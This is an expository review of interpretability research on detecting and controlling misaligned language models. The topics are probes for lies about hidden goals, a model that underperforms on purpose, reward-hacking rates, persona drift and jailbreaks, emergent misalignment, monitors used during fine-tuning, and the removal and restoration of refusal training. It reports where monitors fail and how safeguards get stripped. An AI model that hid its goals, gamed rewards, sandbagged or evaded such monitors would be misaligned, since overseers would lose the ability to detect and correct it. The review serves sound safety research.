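Al Zami and colleagues controlled for this by keeping only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72 on these replies, but the top 2.5 per cent of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733. Random directions can score this high because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. On lies about knowledge, the persona directions in Llama therefore seem to respond mainly to wording.

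Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for this purpose, and it did better. They contrasted questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the random range in both. It exceeded that range only narrowly in Qwen and not at all in a small test on Gemma. The two sets of questions also differ in topic and form, so even this direction may not measure knowledge alone. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of honest answers, no detector caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model.

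### Larger and more varied training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results using 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. They trained on *contextual* falsehoods, in which the model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, so they can be labelled from the transcript alone. They then tested on *introspective* falsehoods, which can be labelled only with some knowledge of the model. For example, a model that denies having a hidden goal is lying only if it has one.

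The tests included eight deceptive models, seven of the kinds used by Cooney and colleagues and one new one. For five of the eight, the main probe distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that underperforms in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the mathematics model may not believe that it has the hidden goal when asked. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

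These results show that probes can transfer from contextual to introspective lies, but they provide little evidence about a single "lie direction", because the main probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. The test also excluded ambiguous cases. It kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged.

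A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probe did better in some other tests, mostly with smaller models.

The new model was trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to paying customers and to deny this goal. The probe detected the false denials almost perfectly when the system prompt described a paying customer. For free users, with whom the model behaved normally, it caught only 2 per cent of the same denials at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. This is no better than chance, so the probe wouldn't help an auditor who asked only as a free user. Perhaps the model doesn't represent the goal as its own when it talks to free users.

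### Detecting reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, a model earns its reward without doing the intended task, for example by copying an answer key or exploiting a faulty test. It can do this without saying anything false. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, on three common tests for agents, and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts. These figures depend on a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions after being told to solve the problem independently.

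Goodfire found its direction as a difference in means on simple synthetic code examples rather than on the long agent runs it wanted to monitor. To interpret the direction, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most, and found passages about computers built to do well only on speed tests and about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information. This links the direction to cheating as a subject. It doesn't establish the claim in the title, that the model knows it is cheating, because such a direction could also be active when a model honestly discusses or prevents cheating.

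According to Goodfire, its probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' reasoning, and worked well outside their training data. Probes also take much less compute to run than a second language model. A probe that catches cases a text monitor misses is a useful addition, but it isn't necessarily the better detector, because the text monitor may catch cases the probe misses. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

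False alarms are less of a problem here than with rare lies, because reward hacking is common. If half of all attempts involve hacking, a probe that catches 90 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other attempts raises one false alarm for every 18 hacks it catches.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) built a similar monitor for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B and compared its results with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. It trained the monitor on activations from two fine-tuned copies of each model, one trained only on reward hacking and the other only on ordinary instructions. The labels show which copy produced an activation, not whether the answer was a hack. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace in activations even on unrelated text, so the monitor may partly detect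 the fine-tuning rather than reward hacking.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on deceptive behaviour by Gemini agents that used tools under pressure. Gemini's weights are closed, so the study replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and read that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. Since it had no access to Gemini's activations, it must have recognised falsification from the transcript, as a text monitor would. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent.

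## Do persona directions reveal a shift towards misaligned behaviour?

A lie detector scores one answer at a time, but some harmful changes make a model hostile or reckless on many subjects, as if it were playing a different character. Researchers call such a character a *persona* and look for directions that show which one a model is playing. Developers could use a reliable persona direction to detect that a model had become *misaligned*, or harmful in ways they did not intend, without testing separately for every kind of bad behaviour.

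### Which characters can a model play?

In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by all kinds of people and fictional characters. Post-training then teaches it to answer as one character, the helpful Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the other characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play.

The 275 roles ranged from consultant and reviewer to ghost and hive. For each role, each of five system prompts was combined with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge model removed answers in which the model had not taken on the role. It also separated full from partial role-play, so one role could produce two vectors. Each vector is the mean activation at the middle layer over the tokens of the remaining answers.

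Principal component analysis of these 377 to 463 role vectors showed that a few directions explain most of the differences between roles. It took 4 components to explain 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Each role vector is an average, so this variance leaves out most of the differences between individual answers. On ordinary chats, the persona components explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations.

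The first component had bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. Because the three models have different activation spaces, Lu and colleagues compared the roles' positions along this component in each model. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair. On the second component, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma.

The models' normal Assistant answers lay almost at one end of the first component, so Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* directly, as the mean activation of normal answers minus the mean activation of fully role-played answers. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models.

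Post-training doesn't seem to create these distinctions. When the researchers fed the chat model's answers to the base version of Gemma and repeated the analysis, the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. The base model only read the role-play, so this shows that it distinguishes text by different characters, but not that it can play them. In a more direct test, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the Assistant, and the models completed phrases such as "My job is to" with more mentions of therapists and consultants and fewer of religious callings. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters from pretraining, with the idea of being an AI added later.

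### Drifting away from the Assistant

Steering away from the Assistant persona made all three models more likely to take on the identity of a role they were given. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen". With steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

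Steering towards the Assistant significantly lowered the success rate of jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, mostly by replacing the models' harmful answers with harmless ones rather than with refusals. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, while the same questions without a jailbreak produced harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time.

Models can also leave the Assistant persona when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The researchers call this movement *persona drift*.

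The models seem to react mainly to the user's latest message, rather than sliding slowly as "drift" suggests. The text of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous answer. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away. Models can also return to the Assistant's range. After a jailbreak had made Qwen act as a broker of insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

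To test whether drift makes harm more likely, the researchers assigned the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The model's position on the axis after the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, or about 15 to 27 per cent of the variance. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Models playing angels and demons lay about equally far from the Assistant, but those playing demons gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures distance from the model's usual persona and does not distinguish harmless alternatives from dangerous ones.

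### Activation capping

*Activation capping* steers only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. If *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the lowest projection allowed, each activation *h* becomes

*h* − min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0) *v*

Suppose *τ* is 3. An activation with a projection of 2.2 gets 0.8 times *v* added, which raises its projection to 3. An activation with a projection of 4 stays as it is.

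Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They set the threshold *τ* close to the average for normal Assistant answers, so capping probably changed many harmless answers too. This makes the stable test scores more impressive. But they chose the layers and the threshold using these same scores, so capping may work less well on new jailbreaks.

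They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Llama had become the exclusive companion of a distressed simulated user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it suggested contact with other people and treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. The replay kept the user's original messages, so it doesn't show how a real person would have reacted to the changed answers.

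### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's persona more permanently. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It is puzzling that training on insecure code should give a model something like a malicious persona.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A version of GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct answers did not produce the effect.

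Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made a reasoning model misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already had a representation of a broadly bad character, which training only had to activate.

In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ranked the features by how much their activation rose after harmful fine-tuning, then steered with the top 1,000. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly responds to speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned versions less misaligned. Several of the other strong features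 concerned sarcasm.

This suggests an explanation for emergent misalignment. A bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so amplifying such a character helps the model predict the training examples. The character's other habits then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

The toxic persona feature was more sensitive to bad training data than the test questions were. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent for models fine-tuned on health advice and at 75 per cent for models fine-tuned on code. Each mixture was used to train a separate model, so the result doesn't show that the feature's activation rises early in a training run that later produces a misaligned model.

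It also helped that the researchers knew what they were looking for and had questions that elicited it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise their importance. Because GPT-4o is closed, outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on it.

### Monitoring seven traits during fine-tuning

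Nghiem and colleagues tested whether trait directions can track emergent misalignment in open models as it develops. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and the seven trait directions from the earlier extraction example: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They computed the directions once, before fine-tuning, and kept them fixed.

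For fine-tuning, they used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Every ten steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations at the last token. If *h̄*₀ is this average before training and *h̄*ₖ the average at checkpoint *k*, the drift on trait *t* is

(*h̄*ₖ − *h̄*₀) · *d*ₜ

where *d*ₜ is the trait's direction. Each checkpoint thus yields seven numbers, which the researchers divided by the length of *h̄*₀ to make the models comparable.

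The researchers first fine-tuned the models on four datasets: insecure code, a mixture containing some harmful compliance, bad medical advice and ordinary mathematics. One axis explained 78.6 per cent of the variance in the final drift. Models that moved along it became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking, as measured by the seven directions. The main axis still explained 67 to 98 per cent of the variance within each model after the researchers corrected for overlap between the directions, which could have produced a dominant axis by itself.

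In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, only less far, so it would be wrong to call this a misalignment axis. Distance alone isn't enough to separate harmful from harmless training either. Two Llama runs ended at about the same point on the axis, but one model gave misaligned answers 4 per cent of the time and the other 29 per cent.

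The monitor therefore uses all seven numbers. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the drift. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6 per cent of its answers misaligned. They then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from runs on three new datasets. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251 (2.0 per cent).

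| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | False alarms (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.989 |
| Main drift axis only | 18.9 | 4.8 | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7 | 25.5 | 0.939 |
| Total change in activations | 24.0 | 2.0 | 0.959 |
| Seven principal components | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0.957 |
| Small sparse autoencoder | 31.8 | 19.9 | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 | 0.763 |

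Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent. The choice of traits therefore matters. But several simpler inputs ranked the checkpoints almost as well as the traits did, as measured by AUROC, so much of the traits' advantage comes from a threshold that carried over to new datasets. The low error rates also depend on the random forest. With the same seven numbers, another tree-based method had a false-alarm rate of 11.6 per cent, and a linear regression missed 16.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and had a false-alarm rate of 21.1 per cent.

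A monitor could do well in these tests by detecting any large change. To rule this out, the researchers took 1,000 prompts about extreme sports and trained each model once on reckless answers and once on safe answers to the same prompts. After training on the reckless answers, the models gave misaligned answers 7 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.5 per cent after training on the safe ones. Llama drifted 72 per cent as far on the safe answers as on the reckless ones, but the monitor predicted only 21 per cent as much misalignment. Over all four models, the monitor missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent. This is the best evidence that the seven numbers capture something about harmful content beyond the amount of training. The exception was Qwen, for which the monitor missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

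### How far the monitor can be trusted

The monitor doesn't usually give advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the first dangerous checkpoint four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and after it four times. It is still useful for screening because it takes little compute. It only has to process 115 prompts, while testing the model's behaviour means generating answers and having another model grade them.

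A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models is also unreliable on a new model. It missed no dangerous checkpoints on Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), with 7.4 per cent false alarms, but it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints on Qwen 2.5 14B. Recalibrating it on that Qwen model's own training runs lowered the misses to 16.4 per cent, but this requires deliberately making the new model misaligned several times.

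The monitor never raised an alarm on models that were misaligned before the run began, as expected of a method that measures change from the starting point. A company that receives a fine-tuned model from someone else would face the same problem unless it also had the original. Recalibration gave a poor compromise between missed detections and false alarms. For example, with the danger threshold raised to 22 per cent misaligned answers, the monitor missed 21 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and had a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

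Changing the training method mostly makes the threshold less reliable. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the AUROC was still 0.93, but the monitor missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. Full fine-tuning moved the activations about as far as they would go within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. Even rewording the prompts that define the traits raised the miss rate from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent.

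The calibration data must also include suitable examples of harmful training. The monitor missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers left all harmful-advice datasets out of the calibration data, and 68 per cent when they also left out the extreme-sports data. They have not tested the monitor on hidden backdoors or reinforcement learning.

The trait names also do not explain what the monitor detects. The traits that contributed most differed between models, and using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same decisions on the new datasets as using all seven traits.

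### Is the direction specific to misalignment?

A direction that predicts misalignment may not control it. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) tests this by steering four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Syed fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and recorded its activations on 115 prompts before and after fine-tuning. The direction is the difference between the mean activations before and after, taken at the last layer.

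Projections on this direction separated the two sets of activations with 99.6 per cent accuracy (229 out of 230) in every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Syed computed the direction from the same prompts. The direction may also capture only the constant trace that Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning.

Syed therefore repeated the procedure in Qwen with secure code. The resulting direction had an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent and an effect size of exactly zero, which Syed takes as proof that the original direction depends on the harmful content. But almost any fine-tuning should change the activations a little, and a difference in means would then separate the prompts used to compute it better than chance. An effect of exactly zero may mean the secure-code training was not active during the test.

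The steering results are more informative. Syed counted how many of the 115 answers contained code or references to insecure programming, which happened often after fine-tuning even when the question had nothing to do with programming. Subtracting each model's own direction reduced this number considerably:

| Model | Answers with code | Reduction with own direction | Reductions with directions from other models |
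|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 38 | 43 (Gemma) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 51 | 46 (Qwen), 23 (Gemma), 13 (Ministral) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 21 | none |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 38 | 25 (Qwen), 20 (Gemma) |

In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and perpendicular directions of the same length changed at most two answers. In Gemma, one of four random directions had at least half the effect of the real direction. Adding the direction to the original models had a much smaller effect. It raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and did not raise it in the others. The direction therefore seems necessary for some of the behaviour but not sufficient. Unwanted code is a sign of this particular training and is not itself malicious, so the direction could represent "write code" rather than a harmful persona.

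To transfer directions between models, Syed fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Six of the twelve transfers reduced the number of answers with unwanted code, by 13 to 46. But in all six, at least one control direction achieved at least half the reduction, and random directions generally did about as well as the transferred ones. In Llama, random vectors of the same length as the model's own vector had almost no effect, while those of the same length as the vector mapped from Qwen had a large effect. This is probably because the mapped vectors were much stronger than the model's own, enough to disrupt the model whatever their direction. A large effect after transfer is therefore not evidence that two models share a misalignment direction.

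### Do misaligned models share a circuit?

Fine-tuned versions of the same model are easier to compare because their components correspond. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They then looked for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, that contribute to misalignment in all three versions.

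For each version, they computed a direction as the difference in mean activation between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 towards that direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. Even one shared head would be very unlikely if the rankings were unrelated.

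The heads also affected behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model while it generated answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

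The random heads came from the same layers, and the figures are averages over ten sets. Replacing the selected heads did not make the answers less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned versions. Copying their outputs from one version to another restored, on average, 59 to 119 per cent of their effect on the model's preference for a misaligned answer.

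This is good evidence that these heads contribute to misalignment in this model, but they are not the whole mechanism, because 11 to 23 per cent of answers remained misaligned. The generation test used only nine prompts. All three versions came from the same original model and had similar training. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from answers written by the medical version, so the overlap may be smaller with independently written answers. Nobody has tested whether anything similar holds between model families.

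### Auditing which traits a model can be pushed towards

Persona directions can also show which traits a released model does not usually express but can be steered to express. Zeng and colleagues examined 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, covering general personality, therapy, primary-school teaching and work as an agent. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100 in the models' answers, with and without steering. The researchers called a trait *natural* if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added little. They called it *steerable* if it scored lower and steering raised it by at least 10 points, and *intractable* if steering failed or they could not compute a vector for it.

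In Qwen, 24 traits were natural, 28 were steerable and one was intractable. In gpt-oss, 29 were natural, 18 were steerable and six were intractable. All nine traits for agents, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results considered ten of the 17 therapy traits undesirable, and none of those ten was natural in either model. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models normally avoid, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

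A direction for a harmful trait can therefore exist in a model that behaves well, so finding one isn't evidence of misalignment. Detecting a shift requires measuring whether the model's activations have moved along the direction, but the audit scored only the answers. It also didn't use random directions as a control. This matters especially for hallucination, because steering in any direction might cause it if the steering is strong enough to disrupt the model.

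Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen towards two general traits at once, testing all 171 pairs. In 40 pairs, all made up of two steerable traits, both traits became much weaker than when steered alone. They conclude that natural traits act as anchors. However, a natural trait scores highly without any steering, so a second vector should weaken it less. The result may therefore partly follow from how natural and steerable traits are defined.

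The full procedure takes about 10 hours per trait on one GPU. The researchers therefore suggest first scoring unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions, then steering only for traits that score below 70. This shortcut agreed with the full results for 92.5 per cent of traits in Qwen and 88.5 per cent in gpt-oss. High agreement is expected because the definition of a natural trait also uses the unsteered score.

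Safety training can hide a trait from such an audit, as it did with "evil" in gpt-oss. When Zeng and colleagues added the vector from a variant fine-tuned to be amoral to the original model, the average "evil" score reached 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, so many answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil. When the vector failed to produce an evil answer, the model's written reasoning sometimes started towards harmful content and then turned back to the safety policy.

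## Can these directions be used to check or preserve safety training?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and publish the result. One survey counted 8,608 such modified versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These complied with 74 to 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 per cent for the originals. Companies may therefore want to check that a downloaded model's safety training is intact, and to preserve that training when they fine-tune a model.

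### Scanning a released model

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), an open-source tool from Google. AMS tests three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests that the model should refuse. For each concept, it runs 16 pairs of prompts through the model. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. AMS computes the difference in means at the last token, projects the activations onto it and calculates

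separation = (*m*₊ − *m*₋) / √((*s*₊² + *s*₋²) / 2)

Here *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the mean projections of the two classes, and *s*₊ and *s*₋ are their standard deviations. AMS uses the layer with the highest separation and scores a model by its lowest separation among the three concepts. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and is rated "critical" below 2.0. If the projections are normally distributed, 3.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99 and 2.0 to 0.92, so even a "critical" model may separate the classes fairly well.

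An optional second test compares the model with a clean copy of the original. It requires a cosine above 0.8 between the two models' directions and a change in separation of less than 20 per cent. The whole scan takes 10 to 40 seconds because the model doesn't generate any answers.

Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were ordinary instruction-tuned models, two were base models, and five were versions that others had modified to refuse less. In leave-one-out testing, which holds out each model in turn and sets the thresholds on the other 13, AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71 per cent. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 88 per cent.

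The separation scores are also noisy. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals had a median width of 3.4, more than twice the width of the warning band. The scores also tend to be too high, because AMS measures the separation on the same prompts it uses to find the direction.

Whether AMS detects a modification depends on how somebody made it:

| Modification | Example | Separation | Cosine with original direction | Test that detects it |
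|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training, or training on data without refusals | Base models, Dolphin | 0.5–1.4 | not needed | Separation |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | 0.30 | Separation |
| Refusal direction removed from the weights | Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 0.84 | Comparison with original |
| Fine-tuning that changes only behaviour | DarkIdol (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.45 | preserved | None |

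The Gemma result is less certain than it appears in the table. The cosine of 0.84 is above the required 0.8, so the model would pass if that were the only criterion.

The check failed most clearly on DarkIdol, which complied with 97 per cent of harmful test prompts even though its separation was far above the threshold for a pass. A model's activations can distinguish harmful requests from benign ones even when the model answers both.

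A pass is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Across the 14 models, separation on harmful content had a correlation of −0.55 with compliance, which accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance in compliance, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant. A failure is a better reason for concern, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had a separation of 1.39 on harmful content and complied with 95 per cent of the harmful prompts, although it was labelled as a standard instruction-tuned model and its file had not been substituted.

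Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), published before these results, made stronger claims. It described safety structure as collapsing when somebody removes safety training, and suggested running AMS automatically to keep unsafe models out of production. Holding back models that fail AMS is reasonable, but approving models because they pass would let DarkIdol into production.

### Penalising movement during fine-tuning

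A developer who controls the fine-tuning can try to stop the damage as it happens. Zhu and colleagues, who used the CKA ratio to find the layers where reasoning training most affected harmful prompts, added a penalty at those layers. They took 520 harmful requests, paired each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and computed the difference in means between the two in the original model. If *d* is the displacement at one layer, meaning the change in the activation since training began, projected onto this safety direction, the training loss becomes

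loss = prediction loss + *γ* × mean of *d*² over the chosen layers

They set *γ* to 0.5. With displacements of −2 and 1 in two layers, the penalty is 0.5 × (4 + 1)/2 = 1.25. Because the displacements are squared, the penalty discourages movement towards refusal as well as away from it. The training needs no safety examples beyond the pairs that define the direction.

| | 3B original | 3B fine-tuned | 3B with penalty | 7B original | 7B fine-tuned | 7B with penalty |
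|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Graduate-level science (%) | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| Competition mathematics 2024 (%) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Competition mathematics 2025 (%) | 0.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 9.6 |

The penalty returned harmful answers to roughly their original level in both Qwen2.5 models. Its effect on ability is harder to judge. Science scores were 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, while some mathematics scores rose and others fell, on tests of only 30 problems each. Ordinary fine-tuning had also brought little improvement, so the experiment can't show whether a model could keep a large gain in reasoning under the penalty. The penalty worked partly by making the 7B model less likely to adopt the extended reasoning in its training data.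 Some loss of ability is plausible, given how much safety and general ability overlap in the weights.

On the 3B model, the penalty failed at first. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to layers 20 to 26, the displacement there fell almost to zero, but safety did not recover because the activations in later layers still moved as far as they had without the penalty. Monitoring only the penalised layers would have missed this failure. Harmful answers decreased only after they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32.

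This penalty may also be needed only in some cases. Reasoning training did not both weaken safety and preserve reasoning in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B, or in the 3B model when it was trained on a different mathematics dataset.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

If the fine-tuning is already finished, one can edit the weights instead. Chhabra and colleagues do this with a method called SPECTRA, which uses the refusal direction *r* of the original chat model. It changes the matrices *W* that write the outputs of attention and MLP blocks at one layer:

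*W*′ = *W* + *α* *rr*ᵀ*ΠW*

The matrix *Π* keeps only the part of the output that lies in the subspace most active on harmful prompts. If a block's output was *h* before the edit, it is now

*h* + *α*(*r*·*Πh*) *r*

The edit therefore acts as steering whose strength depends on the prompt. If *r*·*Πh* is 2 for a harmful prompt and 0.1 for a harmless one, the push is 20 times as strong for the harmful one. But the edit only amplifies an existing refusal signal. If *r*·*Πh* is zero, nothing changes, and if it is negative, the edit pushes away from refusal.

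Chhabra and colleagues found that the original model's direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own in a medical version of Llama 2. They used a simpler edit without *Π* and tested it against GCG, an attack that uses the weights to search for a string of text that defeats refusal. GCG succeeded 31 per cent of the time before the edit, 25 per cent with the fine-tuned model's direction and 4 per cent with the original model's.

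The full method gave uneven results. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the edit. In TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites the harmful request.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG | TAP | Harmful requests in the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
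| Gemma 2, medicine | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Four of the five models already refused at least 99 per cent of plainly harmful requests from a standard set, so for them the edit mostly improved resistance to jailbreaks and to harmful requests in their own field. It had little effect on any model's specialist knowledge. Scores for general abilities rose or fell by a few points. The Gemma finance model had the largest loss, falling from 91 to 86 per cent on a reading test.

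The edit raised refusals of harmless requests by at most 1.3 percentage points, while a comparable weight edit raised them by 5.7 to 9.5 points and ordinary steering by about 90. However, these requests were everyday instructions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test. The researchers also tuned *α* and the size of the subspace for each model, so a new model would need its own tuning. The edit also can't stop someone who has the weights from removing the refusal direction again.

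### Learning preferences without learning flattery

Removing bad data does not work for every behaviour, because sometimes there is hardly any to remove. For example, OLMo 3 7B becomes more sycophantic when it goes through DPO. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for sycophancy in the pairs of answers used for this training. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent, and more of the rejected answers than of the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with a sycophancy probe reduced the behaviour only slightly.

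The likely cause is how the developers made the preference pairs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote most of the preferred answers, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and DPO seems to teach the difference between the two models even when no single answer shows it.

Fel and colleagues therefore penalised the training signal itself. Let *z* be an activation, *v* the sycophancy direction and *g* the gradient of the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer. The dot product *g*·*v* is then the change in the margin for a small step along *v*. The loss is

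loss = DPO loss + *λ* × mean of [(*g*·*v*)(*z*·*v*)]²

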